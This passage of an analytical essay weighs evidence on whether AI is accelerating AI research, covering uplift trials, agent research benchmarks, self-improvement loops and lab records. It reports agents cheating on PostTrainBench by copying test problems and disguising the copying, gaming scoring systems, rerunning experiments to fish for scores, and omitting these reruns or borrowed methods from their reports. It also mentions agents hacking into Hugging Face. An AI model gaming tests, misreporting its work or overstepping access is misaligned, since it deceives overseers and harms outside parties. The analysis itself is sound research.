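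Work without AI took 2.11 times as long as work with it. The real difference is probably larger, because five of the attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit and none of the attempts with AI did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did all the work apart from two set-up steps. A researcher could have spent much of that time on something else, so AI could have cut human effort by well over half.

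The five participants were also among the paper's authors and knew what it was about, and the study included no independent check of whether the reproduced results were right. But the team included Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not known for exaggerating the effects of AI. Reproducing a result is one of the more routine parts of research, because someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment.

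METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving every participant a randomly assigned AI model. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

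This measures the gain from a better model, but not the total effect of AI, because Opus 4.6 may itself have made people much faster. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on what a better model adds when they tried to estimate how strong the software loop is, and repeating the experiment with each new model could supply some. The pilot covers only one task, though, and that task suits AI well because a faster script is much easier to recognise than a better training method.

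Both experiments measured speed on the task itself, which wouldn't reveal problems that appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested for such problems with people building websites. Coding agents improved the results on the first task, but people understood their code less well. PPC Land reports a similar result from an Anthropic trial in which 52 engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI finished only marginally faster and scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without. If people develop research judgement by understanding the details of experiments, saving time this way could hurt a company later. This would matter less if AI soon takes over the judgement too.

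### Why a slowdown in 2025 settled little

A trial of individual developers can show whether particular AI tools changed how fast they did certain tasks, but it can't measure the effect on a whole laboratory's output. Kwa (2026) notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job, and faster coding may just mean that experiments wait longer for chips. Researchers also change which tasks they attempt when AI makes some of them quicker. Measuring the effect on a whole laboratory with a trial would require taking AI away from some frontier companies for months, and there are only a few such companies.

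All four models of automation are compatible with the 2025 slowdown, although people sometimes treated it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The explosion model begins with AI doing a small part of the work, and it doesn't imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should help an expert with five years' experience of a million-line project. The fizzle and Amdahl views don't imply a slowdown either.

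The result counted against people who were confident in early 2025 that AI was already making the best engineers much faster. It should also have made everyone more careful about using self-reported gains in growth models. But it measured how useful AI was at one moment, and the main positions disagree about how that usefulness changes and whether the gains compound.

The later trials are strongest as evidence against the idea that AI's usefulness to researchers had already levelled off in early 2025. They don't show reliably how fast that usefulness is growing, because their participants, tasks and comparisons differ. They also don't settle the dispute between the explosion and Amdahl views. Both views are compatible with a twofold gain on reproducing papers, and no trial has yet measured how much AI helps people decide which experiment to run next.

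## Tests of AI agents doing research on their own

Several teams have given AI agents whole research tasks and let them choose the experiments. In some tasks, the agent has a score to raise and can check it any number of times. In others, it gets only an open question, and experts judge the answer. In 2026, agents with a score to raise often did well, sometimes better than people, while those with an open question did the engineering but failed at the research.

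### Training a small model to a fixed target

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training. The agent starts with a small base model, which has learned to predict text but is bad at following instructions. The agent gets ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, internet access and a benchmark on which to improve the model, but no starter code, training data or advice. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 versions of the task.

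In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to program. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training script and started training on 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. The job timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a software error and, with 48 minutes left, tried again with 30,000. The model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37%, and running the agent itself cost $4.62. An experienced engineer would probably have estimated the training time before starting, but the agent recovered without help.

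The table compares the agents' results with those of the untrained base models and of the versions that the models' developers released. The GPT-5.6 Sol results come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), which ran newer agents under the same rules.

| Score (%), averaged over four models | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (November 2026) | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
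| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| Medical advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

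Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%. In a little over a year, the best agents went from closing about 5% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions to closing 66%.

Some of that gap was easy to close. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples in the prompt, with no training, raises the average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions. Going much further would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or new methods. GPT-5.6 Sol is only slightly above the level they expected to be easy.

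The agents beat the developers at function calling partly because they had the easier job of improving a model on one test, even if its other abilities got worse. Developers need a model that does well on many tasks. However, the agents had only ten chip-hours for post-training, and developers use thousands.

Agents also tended to stick with the first method they tried. In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers. Some wrote as many as ten versions of a training script but mostly changed the data and settings, not the method. *TrainExplorer* addresses this by giving agents a library of over 300 papers to choose methods from and letting them change only one component per experiment. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, this raised the average from 31.7% to 39.0%. So better organisation helps, although in this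 case people identified what the agents were doing wrong.

The rules forbid training on the test questions, but agents broke them. An AI judge flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March. In one of these, the agent copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying. Flagged runs get the untrained model's score, so cheating inflates the results only when the judge misses it.

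### A safety problem with a score

Agents in PostTrainBench mostly apply known methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents an unsolved problem. If AI became better than people at some task, people would need a way to train it without being able to tell reliably which of its answers are right. Researchers study this by using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. A good training method brings out what the strong model already knows instead of teaching it to copy the mistakes.

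The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

Wen and colleagues used the task of picking the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 shared their findings on a forum and reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

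The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because the two researchers were tuning old methods rather than trying to invent new ones, and they had far fewer working hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system without limit, and they exploited this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained the same model many times with different random settings and kept the version that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to tell whether the change was correct.

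The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data after some changes to its settings. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems. It gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with.

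In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner got better results by making the test harder to game. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, including deception and flattery. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, never saw the test questions, and didn't know there was an extra benchmark. On all ten problems, models trained with the agents' top method did better on the extra benchmark than the untrained model. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods didn't generalise. All these models were tiny by frontier standards, so the methods remain untested at production scale.

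Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, allowing up to eight hours per proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. I expect most researchers would also do better with 150 attempts.

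People's contribution to these projects is harder to determine. Wen and colleagues' nine agents did much better when each started from a different, loosely worded research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Clark called proposing directions the only meaningful role people had played and asked when machines would take it over. Chen and colleagues found that agents starting from a researcher's idea did no better than agents choosing their own. But all of these agents had read the same survey of published work, so even the unguided ones had many human ideas to draw on.

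People also chose the problems and built the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues think this will become the main bottleneck, much as Narayanan predicts in the expanding-pie argument. They also suggest that trying many ideas may work as well as research taste. That is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours, as theirs did, but much less so for decisions about a three-month run, because trying 150 of those is impractical.

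### Matching a human invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is also scored, but the task is to invent a new training technique as good as one that people recently invented. Owen (2026) reports the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and Owen and Bye (2026) summarise them in an article with the same title.

The human invention is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program learns only that the program failed, not which part was wrong. But running the program often produces an error message that explains the problem. SDPO shows the model this message and checks how its predictions for each piece of the program change. It then trains the model to make predictions closer to those better-informed ones even when it can't see the message. The model in effect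 acts as its own teacher, providing feedback on each piece of the program.

An agent that had read about SDPO could pass the test from memory. Epoch AI therefore used two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut off their internet access. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments, 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

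GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out of its report. Both reports described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or were based on earlier work. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such research carefully, which would remove some of the benefit of automating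 it.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't say so in its report. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

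This test is demanding and covers only one invention. SDPO is one of the ideas that worked, out of all those that researchers tried around that time. A human team given 3,000 chip-hours to match it might well fail too, and Owen and Bye don't report such a comparison. The result is good evidence that these agents couldn't replace the people behind a successful paper, but we can't use it to compare them with an average researcher.

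### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaced the score with human review. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate budget for chips to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

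The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's own collaborators, since nine of the eleven who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers, however, got scores that meant clear rejection. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper got a 1. The graders objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that didn't follow from the results, and to dense writing. The agent working on tables had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

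Both graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents dropped theirs after small, quick tests. They began with the most ambitious idea and worked down, so giving up on each one quickly left them with the least interesting. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

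Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this test. It covers only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several core members of the team, which includes Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The new agent found better data but, like the first, ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. Unlike the first, it spent its money too quickly, using all $3,000 in just over two days.

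They left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested the same limited version, the model's failure in InnovationEval may be due more to that restriction than to the limits of what Anthropic's models can do.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents can do the engineering, which seems to conflict with Owen and Bye's claim that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck. But getting an experiment to run is different from getting a new method to work. When a new method gives bad results, somebody has to decide whether the idea or the implementation is wrong, so some of what looks like engineering depends on research judgement. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a method known to work, after a few bad results, and the agents in the NeurIPS projects abandoned their best ideas in the same way.

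In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard, which is lower than main-conference standard, and rated their novelty low. Nobody checked those ratings against human judgements. Human peer review isn't very reliable either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

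### When agents improve agents

None of these tests shows a feedback loop, which would require an agent to improve the system that makes the improvements. The agents in PostTrainBench train models far weaker than themselves, and those models do no research.

Some projects have tried to automate the improvement of AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps versions that do well on coding benchmarks. Rewriting an agent is a coding job, so an agent that codes better should also be better at the next rewrite. But parts of the search process are fixed, so the agents can't improve them. Another project, AIDE2, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, using an outer loop that tests each change and keeps the ones that score better.

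*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates many post-training tasks, collects records of agents attempting them, and trains the agents' underlying model on those records. This is closer to the self-improvement loop that people worry about, because the skill ends up in the model and not just in the software around it.

In a small test, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs and asked it to improve the agents' software. It made sweeping changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The agents had made the same mistake in their research.

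A rising score in such a project doesn't by itself show recursive gain, because an optimiser that never changes can improve a product a hundred times in a row. Testing whether the optimiser has improved requires giving the old and new versions the same fresh task, with the same amount of compute and human help, and comparing their progress.

Suppose an agent can make an unfamiliar training script 20% faster in a day, then spends a day rewriting itself. If the new version also makes another unfamiliar script 20% faster in a day, the rewrite has produced no recursive gain. If it manages 24%, there has been one round of recursive gain, and a second rewrite will show whether the gains continue. If the second rewrite raises the figure to 24.8%, it has added only a fifth as much as the first, and at that rate of decline the agent will never get past 25%. If it raises the figure to 28.8%, each rewrite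 has multiplied the speedup by 1.2, and the gains are not yet shrinking.

So recursive gains can be real and still die out, as they do in the growth models when the loop's strength is below 1. Published descriptions of these projects mostly report that agents got better at benchmarks. It would be much more informative to compare how well successive versions make improvements over several rounds. Each round would need new tasks, since Wen and colleagues' agents showed how easily a system can learn the quirks of one scoring method.

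### A lasting limit or a short delay?

On the Amdahl view, the gap between scored tasks and open questions reflects a lasting limit in research judgement. The failures in the NeurIPS projects persisted after a change of model and of software. They also persisted even though the researchers had seen agents settle too early in pilot runs and told them to explore for longer. More time or money probably wouldn't have helped agents that left half their budget unspent. Judgement also remains harder to train than coding, because no program can check it.

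Proponents of the explosion view expect the next few models to close the gap. Agents were also bad at PostTrainBench in the autumn of 2025. Kirgis and colleagues found that the pilot runs, which used Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, were too poor to send to the graders, so more reasoning already helps. Owen and Bye call AI "far from automating AI R&D", but they also say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

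The AI reviewers may be the most important part of the NeurIPS projects. They identified many of the same flaws as the human graders, and if AI can detect bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the results can't show whether the reviewers would reject good papers too. Researchers could test this cheaply by having them also review good papers written by humans, without labelling which are which.

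Running the same kind of test on successive models would help decide between the two views. The questions would have to be new each time, because later models may have been trained on the answers to the old ones. Older models should also be tested on the new questions, since otherwise an easier set could look like progress.

If the explosion view is right, the share of the human gain that agents achieve in a test like InnovationEval should climb from 15% towards 100% within a few generations of models, and original authors should begin to accept agents' papers. Agents should also drop failing approaches and return to promising ones on their own. If the Amdahl view is right, engineering scores should keep rising while these results stay flat, with agents failing for the same reasons each time, even on much larger budgets. One disappointing generation wouldn't confirm the Amdahl view, because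 the explosion view allows for delays. A slow climb, say from 15% to 25% over three generations, would suggest that judgement can improve but that full automation is further off than people who expect an explosion tend to think.

Two papers with one grader each are far too few to detect such a trend. Detecting one would take dozens of questions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that each takes an expert days to review. METR's time horizons are easier to track from model to model, but they are based largely on tasks with checkable results, which agents already do best.

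## What AI companies' own records show

External tests of AI agents cover a few tasks, but the companies have records of nearly all the work their researchers and agents do. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these records in 2026. Chan and colleagues call company reporting incomplete and uneven. For example, the only statement they quote from Google is the general claim that it uses AI in "almost all work that involves writing code".

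The table lists the main trends. OpenAI's October figures come from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code written by Claude | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
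| Anthropic: share of AI research work led by Claude | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: value of the median researcher's daily agent use | Over $600 (mid-August 2026) | $2,400 (October 2026) |

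### More code, most of it extra

Anthropic counts only code that its staff have merged into the company's codebase. The 20% not credited to Claude includes some lines Claude wrote that the tracking missed, as well as code that other software generated automatically, so people wrote less than 20%. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

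AI could write 80% of a company's code without replacing any that people write. If engineers kept writing 100 lines a day and agents added 400, AI would have written 80% of the total. Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic, where the average contributor merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote about 6.4 times the old total. At most, an amount equal to the old total replaced code that people used to write, so at least 5.4 times the old total was additional.

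The productivity gain therefore depends on what the extra code is worth. One guess, in a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

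Some of the extra code is useful but would never have been worth an engineer's time. In April 2026, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. If supervising Claude took one engineer a month, labour uplift on this job was 48. But Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of work.

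### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each company report three things: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how it divides its compute. The 26% figure is Anthropic's first such measurement of AI's share of the research.

To count as leading a task, Claude has to complete most of it, but not all. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example in which Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

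A measure with a cut-off like this can jump even when the underlying change is small. If Claude's contribution to each of a large group of similar tasks grew from 45% to 55%, all of those tasks would start to count. This effect could explain some of the rise from 1% to 26% in five months.

Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time, so a month of routine clean-up counts for far more than a one-hour decision about which training recipe to use. Some of the ratings come from Claude, which may overrate its own work. As a comment on Redwood Research's blog points out, even a perfectly measured share of the work AI does would not show how AI changes what work a company takes on.

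### Which tasks researchers hand over

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The company sorts these tasks by how long it estimates a person would need to do them. It used an updated method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

A change in which tasks researchers delegate could by itself produce the whole increase from 23% to 46%. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks researchers hand over are easy, agents succeed 23% of the time. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of easy tasks to 72%, the success rate rises to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

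OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating harder and longer tasks over time, so the records could also understate how much the agents improved. Agents also improved a great deal on fixed tests such as PostTrainBench in 2026, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

Whether agents succeed unaided also matters. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. For a researcher running ten agents, an agent that needs one hint is much less useful than one that needs none.

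Agent use is easier to measure than success but harder to interpret. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per OpenAI researcher per day. On average, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the daily peak. At the 90th percentile, a researcher's daily use was worth $23,000 at list prices, which are not what OpenAI pays to run its own models. The company says the rise in dollar value partly reflects a switch to more expensive models. All of these figures include agents running useless experiments as well as useful ones.

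Changes in how people behave may be better evidence. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and the company doesn't think the questions have moved to another channel staffed by people. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. OpenAI also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it had more compute by then too.

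### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trials had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own speed.

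METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and thought it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the survey isn't public, so most readers have only Anthropic's summary.

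AI companies can benefit from either a high or a low estimate of what their models can do, depending on how they use the estimate. In the risk report, a low estimate of AI's usefulness supported the finding that the model was safe to release. A high estimate is more useful in a sales pitch, and OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can do with AI, repeats the September report's finding that agents worked 3.1 days for each day of human work.

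In its November survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a trade-off that may be easier to judge than speed. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 40% is the most they would give up, a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them. Each person with agents would then be doing the work of about 1.7 people, far less than the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. Respondents may have understated what they would give up, though, because they were reluctant to lose colleagues even hypothetically.

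The two answers together also imply a weight on compute, α. In the standard growth model, if losing 30% of the compute is as bad as losing 40% of the people, then 0.7^α = 0.6^(1−α), so α is about 0.59, which matches the lowest weight Ho and Whitfill used. With that weight and a fixed stock of chips, the returns to research effort would have to exceed 2.4 for an explosion. Two median answers to hypothetical survey questions are weak evidence, but they come from people who know what both inputs are worth to their own projects.

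### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much a researcher's total output grows when their code output grows eightfold. Kwa calls this increase researcher uplift, which is labour uplift for an individual researcher.

The simplest version of the argument treats research output as C^a × N^(1−a). C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and a is the share of working time that went into code before AI. Kwa sets a at one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked, and assumes AI helps only with code. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

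This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. The true value is unknown, but it makes little difference. The table shows the results of Kwa's equations for three values of the elasticity, assuming that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed per hour (before AI = 1) | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
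|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast coding agents spend less of their time on code, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on it, and a smaller speedup is enough. The calculated uplift is just below three in both cases.

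Kwa's argument also applies to the Amdahl view, which assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding were instantaneous, researchers could only double their other work, by spending all their time on it instead of half. With fixed proportions, they would then need only twice as much code. If they produce eight times as much, either the proportions aren't fixed or most of the extra code isn't needed.

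Most of the objections are versions of the second possibility, that AI uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, by Kwa's rough central estimate, developers wrote 1.83 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much real code, and an uplift of 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That leaves 2.7 times as much real code and an uplift of 1.6. The uplift also depends on the guess about working time. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time on code, eight times as much useful code gives an uplift of 2.

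Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then reached 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem to be three times as wordy as those of late 2025. This is a good reply to the point about length, but it doesn't show that the extra code is valuable, because people may use faster agents to build more things they don't need. Some of the code also goes into Anthropic's products and does nothing for research. The baseline is uncertain too, since Anthropic compares the eightfold figure with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another.

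Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems fair if most of the extra code is useful. Anthropic could check this by randomly sampling the new code and measuring how much of it is still used a few months later.

Even a correct figure for uplift wouldn't show how much faster AI progress should be, because experiments still need chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold uplift if staff really were four times as productive. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that about a fivefold uplift would be enough. METR later estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. If AI caused that increase, METR's estimate fits Redwood's guess much better than Anthropic's.

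### An uneven profile and the Amdahl view

The records are most directly relevant to two rows of the table of predictions: the share of tasks done without human help, and labour uplift. Both rose quickly in 2026, as every view predicts for the early stages of automation. OpenAI's question about trade-offs is relevant to the row that compares the gain from compute with the gain from labour.

The records are less useful for the rows on spending and on demand for researchers. At list prices, the median researcher's agents would cost $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Without figures for salaries and experiment compute, we can't calculate what share of research spending goes to compute. As for demand, EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's staff contributed 77% more work to safety and alignment in September than in January. OpenAI attributes this partly to new hires and partly to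 a July incident in which its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. That looks like the expanding-pie model, since capable agents created new work for people.

At Anthropic, Claude wrote so much code that human review became a bottleneck. AI has already begun to take over this work too, and an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

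The gap between OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and its 25% rate for writing code to run and serve models matters most to the Amdahl view. If a project consists of equal hours of the two, successful agents take no time, and people do the failed jobs at their old speed, people still do 48% of the work and the project goes about 2.1 times as fast. Making the agents perfect at monitoring would raise this only to 2.7 times, while making them as good at writing the serving code as they already are at monitoring would raise it to 4.8. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, which arises because the tasks agents do worst take up most of the remaining time.

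However, the weakness in serving code is poor evidence for the Amdahl view, which depends on bottlenecks that last. A program can measure whether the code is correct and fast, so the 25% figure is more likely to rise than to stay where it is. OpenAI gave only one figure per task, covering August to mid-October, so we can't yet tell whether the gap is closing.

High-level planning is more likely to be a lasting limit. Planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote, even as use of agents grew in every category, according to OpenAI's September report. But this doesn't show that agents plan badly, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to make the plans themselves.

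Anthropic tested research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These scores overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the scores themselves, and is evidence against the idea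 that judgement stays fixed while engineering improves.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. "Helped to generate" could mean that Codex proposed an insight, or only that it ran the experiment that led a person to one. An agent that runs experiments fits easily with the Amdahl view, but one that regularly proposes the key ideas would be strong evidence against it.

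## Whether AI progress has sped up, and why

Company records show how much work researchers and agents do, but not whether the resulting models improve any faster. Measuring that requires comparing models from different years on one scale. The two most widely used scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, both suggest that progress is faster now than in 2023. In November 2026, METR also estimated how much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is due to AI.

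### One score from many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. A model from 2023 would score near zero on a test hard enough for today's models, and the tests that suited it are now too easy. ECI therefore links many benchmarks, using a statistical model to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit all the known results.

Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a medium one, while a new model scores 90% on the medium test and 10% on a hard one. In the simplest version of the method, the gap in ability between the two models equals the gap in difficulty between the easy and medium tests, so researchers don't have to run the old model on the hard test.

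AECI, Anthropic's version, also covers the company's unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments that replots METR's graph, puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate was about 15 points a year.

The index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distances between them. If scores rise by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year only if every point represents the same gain in capability. If points higher on the scale represent smaller gains, progress may hardly have sped up at all. Claims about acceleration therefore depend on assumptions about how hard the newer tests are compared with the older ones.

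Which AI models are included also matters. To test whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fits eight possible trends to four versions of the data. In one version, it draws straight lines between successive record-setting models, because otherwise a company could seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

### Task length in human hours

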